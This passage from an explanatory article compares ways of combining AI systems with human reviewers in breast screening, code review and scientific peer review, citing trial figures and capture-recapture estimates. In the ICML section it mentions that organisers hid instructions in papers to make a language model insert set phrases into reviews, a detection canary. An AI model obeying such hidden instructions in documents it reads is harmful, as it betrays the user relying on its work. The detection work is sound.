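Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The right diagnosis tended to accumulate points from several sources, because they agreed on it more often than on any particular wrong one. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have left out very common and very rare conditions, so the researchers regard the gains as an upper limit for clinical practice. The models were also early ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

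This kind of weighting requires a human judgment on every case and leaves the final decision to a formula, so the result may be one that no person chose. The weights can also become outdated when the organisation changes its AI or its staff. A tree avoids both problems, and Zöller and colleagues suggest one to save expert time. In their version, a second expert would also review a case when the first is unsure, even if the AI agrees with the first, so some mistakes that the two share would be checked again.

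## How breast cancer screening combines AI and radiologists

Breast screening programmes used something close to a confirmation tree long before they had AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, and many programmes send disagreements to a further reader or a panel. Researchers can add an AI to this process, or replace one reader with it, and compare the results with those of the existing process. For this reason, breast screening is the best-documented use of combined AI and human review. Screening also eventually reveals many of the cancers that every reviewer missed.

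If readers suspect cancer, the programme invites the woman back for further tests, which is called a *recall*. A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. Before a recall, readers can refer a difficult scan to a *consensus discussion*, in which two or more radiologists look at it again and decide together. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

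Most review records don't include the faults that every reviewer missed. Interval cancers provide this information for breast screening, but they are an imperfect count of misses. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of Swiss women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 68.9% of them. This share depends heavily on how much the radiologists know when they look again. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that readers miss in one round and find in the next.

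### Two human readers

A second human reader improves detection even without AI. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers, while two readers, with arbitration of their disagreements, caught 73.9% at almost the same specificity. If the second reader were as good as the first, their errors were uncorrelated and every flag led to a recall, the pair would catch about 87%. They probably fell short of this because some cancers were invisible to anyone, both readers found the same ones difficult, and arbitration cleared some women whom one reader had flagged.

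#### Hiding the first reader's decision

Screening programmes have also compared second readers who know the first reader's decision with "blinded" ones who do not. In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2015), Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues studied 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. The programme switched between the two arrangements every month and recalled a woman if either reader flagged her. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed records of 1,119,191 women in England, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements.

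| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded | England, blinded | England, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screened | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |

In the Netherlands, sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without it. Blinding produced about four extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Under the Dutch rule, the second reader's opinion matters only when the first reader has cleared the scan. The lower recall rate without blinding therefore suggests that second readers flagged fewer scans when they could see that the first reader had cleared them.

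In England, by contrast, seeing the first reader's decision seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with recalls. They disagreed with 39% of the first reader's recall decisions when blinded and 33% when not, but seeing the decision made almost no difference on scans that the first reader had cleared. When both readers agree on a recall, the scan usually skips arbitration, which might have cleared the woman. This could explain why blinding went with fewer recalls in England and more in the Netherlands.

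The English evidence is weaker because most centres either always blinded the second reader or never did. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). Blinding the second reader cannot affect the first, so part of the difference in recall must come from the centres themselves.

#### Changing the order of the scans

The CO-OPS trial tested another way to make two readers miss different cancers, by changing the order in which they read the scans. English readers work through mammograms in batches, and researchers suspected that attention fades as a batch goes on. Two readers who follow the same order would then be least alert on the same women's scans. In the trial, software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips,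 Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres.

The change had no measurable effect. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order, and they disagreed about equally often. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the data, found that sensitivity did not fall even over 200 mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Readers also became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. Fading attention was therefore not a major cause of shared misses here, which may explain why changing the order made no difference.

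### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023).

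An AI system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, which about 7% did. The radiologists could see the score from the start, so this part of the review was AI-first. On scans that scored 8 or more, the system could also mark suspicious areas. This part was human-first, because radiologists read the scan without the marks before turning them on. Radiologists were also told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

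The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and a report by the cancer news site ecancer.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
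|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. The researchers did not measure the hours saved, and the number of consensus meetings did not fall.

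#### What non-inferiority means

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers. Because AI support saves so much work, a programme might accept it even if it were slightly worse than double reading. In a *non-inferiority* trial such as MASAI, researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, and the new procedure passes if the confidence interval rules out anything beyond that margin. MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers than in the control group.

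The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end, which would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women, is just inside the margin, so the procedure passed. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The expert panel's position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* called the 12% reduction non-significant but concluded that the trial confirmed that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening. The main reasons to adopt this procedure are now the reduced workload and higher sensitivity.

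#### Where the higher sensitivity comes from

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

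Random assignment should give the two groups about the same number of cancers, but by the end of the follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer in that group afterwards. Chance could explain some of this gap, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early helps those patients. Others might never have caused harm, and the trial's specificity figure does not include the harm from treating them.

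The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and this increase was mostly in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. Results from later screening rounds could show whether advanced cancers become rarer.

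#### Triage or exposure?

The trial compared two procedures that differed in several ways, any of which could have affected the result. The AI group had fewer readers per scan, and its radiologists saw risk scores and marks on suspicious areas and were told to recall the highest-risk women. Using one reader for most scans is unlikely to have increased detection, since Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The gain therefore probably came from what the radiologists saw and were told, but the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Measuring that would require more groups, such as one in which the AI sorted the scans but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

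The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would reduce missed cancers. Radiologists had good reason to treat high and low scores differently. In an interim analysis of roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, one in 14 scans with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. A programme that used the same AI for triage but hid its scores would lose their effect on radiologists' judgement, whether that effect was good or bad.

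MASAI's results also depend on its comparison group, which was standard double reading where the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The Dutch results suggest that blinded double reading might have been more sensitive, so a programme that already blinds its second readers could gain less from AI than MASAI did.

The effect may also change as radiologists gain experience. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading in the interim analysis and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the system and perhaps trusted it more after learning the results of their recalls. Lång and colleagues warn that greater trust could become over-reliance.

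### An AI as an independent reader

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial (2023), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists in that discussion could see the AI's information. The design was therefore parallel until the discussion and AI-first from then on.

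Because the AI and both radiologists judged every scan, the researchers could compare several processes on the same 55,581 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, gives the main results as ratios to the number of cancers that two radiologists found.

| Readers before the consensus discussion | Cancers found, relative to two radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
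|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and the AI | 1.04 | 1.00 to 1.09 |
| The AI alone | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.04 |

Both alternatives were non-inferior. The process in the second row still involved people, because a flag from the AI led only to a discussion among radiologists. Comparing processes on the same women removes chance differences between groups, which helps explain why these intervals are much narrower than those in MASAI. However, neither alternative ran by itself. If a programme removed one radiologist, the remaining one might read differently, and the consensus panel would see a different mix of cases.

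The gain of 4% is much smaller than MASAI's 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software or the way the radiologists used it could explain the gap. The trials used different AI systems in different programmes, so the gap does not establish that showing radiologists the AI's output works better than independent review. The meta-analysis combined the two trials with a Korean study of single reading, getting a ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55). According to the meta-analysis, this average should not be used because the three studies addressed different questions.

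### A safety net after the radiologist's own reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a "safety net" used in the German study PRAIM. If a radiologist has read and cleared a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious, an alert prompts them to look again. This is human-first review, but the alert interrupts the radiologist on only a small number of scans.

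The AI selected 3,959 scans for the safety net, and radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 of them. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls. Of those recalls, 204 (38%) led to cancer diagnoses. The veterinary radiologists described earlier changed only about 5% of the decisions that conflicted with the AI's. One likely reason for the difference is that PRAIM's alerts were rare and appeared only when the AI rated a scan as highly suspicious.

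The study included 463,094 women. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the overall comparison.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

These differences are less certain than MASAI's because PRAIM did not assign women at random. Radiologists decided whether to use the AI-supported software, and the researchers acknowledge that reading behaviour differed between the groups. If radiologists used the software more often on scans that already looked suspicious, or if the better radiologists used it more, the AI group would contain more detected cancers even if the AI had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

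The safety net's figures depend less on the comparison between the groups, because each of the 204 cancers was on a scan that a radiologist had first cleared. These cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the difference of 1.0 between the groups. But a second radiologist also read each scan and would have flagged some of these cancers anyway, so the alerts led to fewer than 0.8 extra detections per 1,000 women.

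After radiologists in Danish screening began using AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the false alarm rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. These results have a similar weakness, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period.

### When radiologists reject the AI's flag

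In all three designs, a person can still dismiss a cancer that the AI has found. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. They accepted the rest, but 536 of those did not lead to a recall, so only 24% of the alerts led to further tests.

MASAI's radiologists also dismissed many flags, despite the instruction to recall women whose AI scores placed them in the top 1% for risk. They recalled only 38.9% of this group. In the interim analysis, they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. The proportion with cancer among the other 301 was probably much lower, because radiologists chose whom to recall after looking at the scans. Still, 301 is a large number of women to clear from such a high-risk group.

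Finding out how many flags radiologists were wrong to reject requires following the women they cleared and matching any later cancers to the AI's original flags. A smaller study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used scans with known outcomes, with the AI as first reader and a radiologist as second. The radiologists missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had correctly flagged the cancer in 13 of those readings and missed it in the other 32, so better use of its flags could have prevented at most 29% of the radiologists' misses. Radiologists rejected seven of the 13 correct flags when the AI's role was disclosed to them and six when it was concealed, so there is no sign that distrust of AI was the main cause.

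Radiologists dismiss correct flags from human colleagues too. In the Swiss study, 26.1% of interval cancers had gone to a consensus discussion at the previous screening, compared with about 10% of all scans. About half of these, 13.5% of all interval cancers, led to further tests that did not find the cancer. In the other half, roughly one interval cancer in eight, a reader had noticed something and the panel had cleared the woman, although the suspicious area may not have been where the cancer later appeared.

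Arbitration could have cancelled the benefit of blinding in the Dutch programme. A third radiologist later judged the disputed scans, and following those judgments would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% but lowered sensitivity under blinded reading from 83% to 76%. Arbitrating only disagreements about low-suspicion findings may avoid this loss. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader* that doing so reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity. A programme could similarly send weaker AI flags to a panel and automatically recall women for the strongest, but the Dutch study did not test this with AI.

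Automatic recall would be practical only for a very small group. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score of 10 at the earlier screening. If the same share applied to MASAI, about 37 of its 82 interval cancers would have had that score. The interim figures suggest that radiologists cleared about 3,250 women with a score of 10, so roughly one in 90 of those decisions would have been a mistake. Recalling all of these women would have increased recalls about fourfold.

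A newer AI may not make these decisions much easier. The Norwegian researchers compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

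## Reviewing code and scientific papers

Someone who reviews a code change or a manuscript produces a list of faults, and nobody knows in advance how many there are. An editor can merge two such lists without choosing between them, whereas a breast screening programme makes one decision about each woman and has to overrule a reviewer when two disagree. Merging applies the either-flag rule to each finding, so a second reviewer is useful for the real faults that the first one missed. A reviewer who finds a few of these can add more than one whose long list mostly repeats what the first reviewer found.

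### Estimating how many faults remain

Suppose a person finds 12 faults in a document, and an AI working separately finds 20. Six faults are on both lists, so together they have found 26. The AI found six of the person's 12 faults, or half. If those 12 are a fair sample of all the faults, the AI has found about half of the total, which must then be about 40:

estimated total = (person's faults × AI's faults) / shared faults = 12 × 20 / 6 = 40

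About 14 faults therefore remain. This method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. In software inspection, several people read the same code or design document to look for faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in this field to 1992. A team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect again.

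The estimate becomes misleading if the person sees the AI's list first. Suppose they again report 12 faults, but 10 of them are now on the AI's list. The formula gives a total of 24, and the two lists contain 22 different faults, so only two seem to remain. If the document really has 40, then 18 remain, and the review has found four fewer than before. The estimate also falls if the person finds everything they would have found alone and copies four more faults from the AI. It is then 16 × 20 / 10 = 32, and six faults seem to remain instead of 14.

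#### When the assumptions fail

Even without exposure, the formula works only if every finding is a real fault. If five of the 14 faults that only the AI reported were not real, the AI would have found 15 real faults, and the corrected estimate would be 30 faults in total, with nine still to be found.

It also assumes that the faults one reviewer finds hard to spot are no harder than average for the other. If both find the same faults hard to spot, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, if the document had another 30 faults that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 12, 20 and 6 and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 70. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of fault, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

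*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture models into four types, according to whether they allow some faults to be easier to find than others and whether they allow reviewers to differ in skill. The formula above allows reviewers to differ in skill but assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Models that drop this assumption rely on how many faults were found by one reviewer, by two, by three and so on, so two reviewers' lists provide little information for them.

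In software inspection, capture-recapture models have usually underestimated the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and improved the estimates with a correction based partly on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to adjust the models using their errors on earlier inspections, and found that this approach has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial.

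With only two inspectors, one person and one AI, the estimate is uncertain, and small fault counts make it more so. For this reason, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single figures. For the example with six shared faults, one standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 38 remaining faults, even if every assumption holds. A high estimate therefore gives reviewers good reason to keep looking, but they can't rely on a low estimate to decide when to stop.

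### Starting a code review from an AI's comments

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers begin with an AI's review. Twenty-nine developers reviewed short Java or Python programs in which the researchers had planted faults such as logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review listing every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review but told the developers that it came from an AI.

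| | No starting review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Starting issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

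Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues than those who worked without it, but found no more of the planted faults. GPT-4's own reviews contained 42% of those faults on average, so the developers added few. Had they worked separately from GPT-4, the merged lists would have included about 71% of the planted faults if their misses were uncorrelated (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). However, the study is small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a fault is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them.

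The extra issues GPT-4 found were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving these issues an average of 1.6 and the planted faults 2.2, though their ratings agreed only moderately.

Developers who started with GPT-4's review also tended to comment on the lines it had already mentioned. Each review covered a similar number of lines in all three conditions, but those who started without a review differed more from one another, so their 24 reviews together covered 30% more lines. Commenting on the same lines does little harm to a single review, but it reduces what a team gains by merging several.

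The AI didn't save time either. Reviews took longer with it, even when the starting review was entirely correct, although the differences in the table could be due to chance. Developers still had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues recommend human-first review instead. They did not test that order but inferred its benefit from the problems with AI-first review. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a stronger one would leave fewer serious faults for people to find. Developers may also prefer to start with an AI review. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that opened with an AI review and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and it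 does not show which version finds more faults.

Tufano and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, Spadini and colleagues found that seeing existing review comments helped people find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. In the other, Fregnan and colleagues changed the order of the files in a code change and found that people were more likely to catch bugs in the files they saw first. Two people reviewing the same code change might therefore miss fewer bugs between them if each started with a different file, although reading mammograms in opposite orders made no difference in the CO-OPS trial.

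### What AI reviewers add to human reviews of papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the official human reviews and from reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI system could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, but not the human reviews. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

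| | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Part of this advantage may come from the instructions, which limited each AI to five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine, and longer lists usually include more minor points.

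#### Measuring the overlap

To find out how much the reviewers repeated one another, the researchers compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. They counted a pair as similar if both criticisms had the same target and substance. For example, two complaints that Figure 2 lacks error bars are similar even if they cite different evidence, but a complaint about its error bars is not similar to one about its colours. There were 65,704 pairs, so the researchers used another AI model to judge them. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set, and the researchers corrected the results for its errors.

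About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 5% of the pairs from one human and one AI, and 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

These percentages exaggerate the difference between AI and human reviewers because they depend on the length of the lists. If each criticism has at most one match, two lists of five can have only five similar pairs out of 25, or 20%. The AI lists averaged 4.2 criticisms, so their maximum is about 24%, and 21% suggests that two AI reviewers raised nearly the same points. The human lists averaged 8.8 criticisms, so their maximum is about 11%. Relative to these maximums, AI reviewers overlapped roughly three times as much as human reviewers did, compared with seven times in the raw percentages.

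A more useful measure is how many of one reviewer's criticisms another reviewer also raised. One AI raised about 27% of the points on a human reviewer's list, and a second human raised about 26%. All three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but would have raised about 61% if their lists had overlapped only by chance. The first AI reviewer therefore adds much more than the second or third. Several similar models would also be a bad choice for the four inspectors that capture-recapture requires, because their overlap would make the review look more complete than it was.

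About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these, 82% were correct, and 48% were correct, significant and well supported. At 4.2 criticisms per paper, one AI reviewer therefore adds about one new criticism per paper, and one that meets all three criteria for every two papers. Human reviewers raised many points that no AI did. The scientists identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long files and exaggerating minor problems.

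#### Planted errors in psychology papers

Combining AI systems helped more when Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The five-criticism limit may explain why the AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers seemed more alike. Under such a limit, each system reports only what it ranks as most important, and the systems may agree on that while differing on smaller errors. The best system in Litvak's test cannot have had the same limit, because it averaged seven correct findings per paper.

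Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed them. Litvak did not count false alarms, so we don't know how many a merged list would contain.

### Feedback on the human review

An AI can check the review instead of the paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews needed none.

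About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system received it along with the paper. It checked the review for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The system pointed to the paper's results for one version of Llama, and the reviewer asked about a newer version instead. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and only they and the conference chairs saw it.

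Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Selecting a review for feedback made it about 14 words longer on average. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 comparisons. But these comparisons covered only reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback, and people tend to rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra text adds nothing.

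Papers in the feedback group were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that AI can get reviewers to express their criticisms more clearly. It did not test whether AI helps them find more faults, because the researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms.

### When reviewers use AI without permission

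*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It compared a ban on reviewers' use of language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to evaluate the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

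The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptance rates. Papers scored an average of 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Scores also did not differ in a second comparison, between randomly assigned reviewers of the same papers.

Many reviewers broke the rules, however. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. The true figures may be higher, because the survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert particular phrases into a review, but this test flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.

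The experiment also measured average scores, which could stay the same even if reviewers who relied on the same model shared its errors. The editor would then have less independent evidence about each paper.

### Giving the AI's assessment to one reviewer

The economist Joshua Gans is mainly concerned with this loss of independent evidence. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) models a journal that has an AI assessment of a manuscript and must decide whether to show the assessment to both human reviewers, one of them or neither. A human review is valuable for what it adds to the AI's assessment. Seeing the assessment may help a reviewer investigate, but if both reviewers see it, they may repeat the AI's mistakes, investigate related questions and overlook the same problems.

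The document with 40 faults can illustrate the trade-off, using invented numbers that don't come from Gans's model. The AI has found 20 faults, leaving 20 for human reviewers to find. Suppose a reviewer without the AI's report finds six of those 20, and a reviewer with it finds eight, because the report saves them time on routine checks. If only one reviewer has the report, the two reviewers' findings are uncorrelated. If both have it, they follow similar leads, and six of the eight faults each reviewer finds are the same.

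| Who receives the report | First reviewer's new faults | Second reviewer's new faults | Found by both | Total new faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| First reviewer only | 8 | 6 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 6 | 10.0 |

Giving the report to one reviewer is best here, because it improves one review and leaves the other independent. Giving it to both would be best if two reviewers with the report shared fewer than 4.4 findings, and giving it to neither would be best if the report cut a reviewer's new findings to fewer than six. The code review experiment suggests that the second case is realistic. Developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have found only about one in seven of the planted faults it had missed, although those faults may have been unusually hard.

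#### Private use and later reports

If both reviewers secretly consult similar chatbots, withholding the journal's report does not make their reviews independent, and the result may be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Sharing the report can then improve the process if it leads reviewers to rely less on their own tools. Even so, Gans finds that giving it to only one reviewer may be better than giving it to both or neither.

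The journal could also hold the report back until both reviews are in, as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code. Gans points out that the report still influences reviewers if they know in advance which issues it will check. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the statistics may concentrate on the theory, which could be a sensible division of work. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, one of the researchers behind the ICLR experiment, says that AI is best at finding objectively verifiable inconsistencies and weaker at judging novelty or significance. But if the AI misses a statistical error, the human reviewers may not have looked for it.

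This kind of specialisation would also distort a capture-recapture estimate. If the person and the AI still found 12 and 20 faults but had only three in common, the estimate would rise from 40 faults to 80, although the document had not changed.

Gans's conclusions are theoretical, and he expects the best policy to depend on how AI affects reviewers' effort, whether they follow the rules and how much monitoring costs. He suggests that journals vary access at random to find out. Effort may matter most. In the model in Hakobyan's *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), reviewers can use AI to produce a plausible report without evaluating the paper, and their effort collapses suddenly once the AI is capable enough. If that happened, a journal could not rely on a reviewer who wasn't given the official report for an independent reading, because that reviewer might submit a chatbot's report instead.

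## Testing a review process and monitoring it

An editor who gives one reviewer an AI report, or a clinic that adds a tie-breaker, needs to know whether the change helped. This is hard to find out because a fault that every reviewer missed leaves no record. The case looks sound until the fault causes harm, and even then people may not trace the harm back to the review. An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers agree and how often the human reviewer overrules the AI, but neither figure measures how many faults get through.

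### Two processes with the same agreement rate

Two review processes can have the same agreement rate but very different error rates. Suppose that in one organisation, a person and an AI each err on 2% of cases, and their errors are uncorrelated. They agree on 96% of cases, and about one agreed verdict in 2,400 is wrong. In a second organisation, the person and the AI would each err on 10% of cases if they worked separately, but the person sees the AI's verdict first and copies it 78% of the time. They also agree on 96% of cases, but one agreed verdict in 12 is wrong.

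The person overrules the AI on 4% of cases in both organisations. A change in that rate is as hard to interpret as the rate itself, because overrides become rarer both when the AI improves and when people stop checking it. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers on some cases would show whether they were judging the cases themselves. Agreement would stay at 96% in the first organisation and fall to 82% in the second.

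Agreement between reviewers can be misleading even when they can't see each other's verdicts. Kim and colleagues had AI models review *Nature* papers separately, yet 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different models were similar, compared with 13.5% of pairs from the same model's review.

### Random audits and planted faults

Under the either-flag rule, about 8,650 of the 10,000 cases in the running example pass. They include three faults if the reviewers' errors are uncorrelated and about seven if the correlation is 0.3. An organisation could look for these faults by auditing a random sample of the passed cases, or plant its own faults and count how many pass.

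| | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults that pass | 3 | 7 |
| Average number found by auditing 1,000 passed cases | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the audit finds none | 69% | 42% |
| Planted faults that pass, out of 200 | 6 | 15 |

The audit finds less than one fault on average in either situation, even if the auditor recognises every fault, so finding none is weak evidence that the process works. Even if the reviewers missed 15 faults, the most their separate miss rates allow, an audit of this size would find none about 16% of the time.

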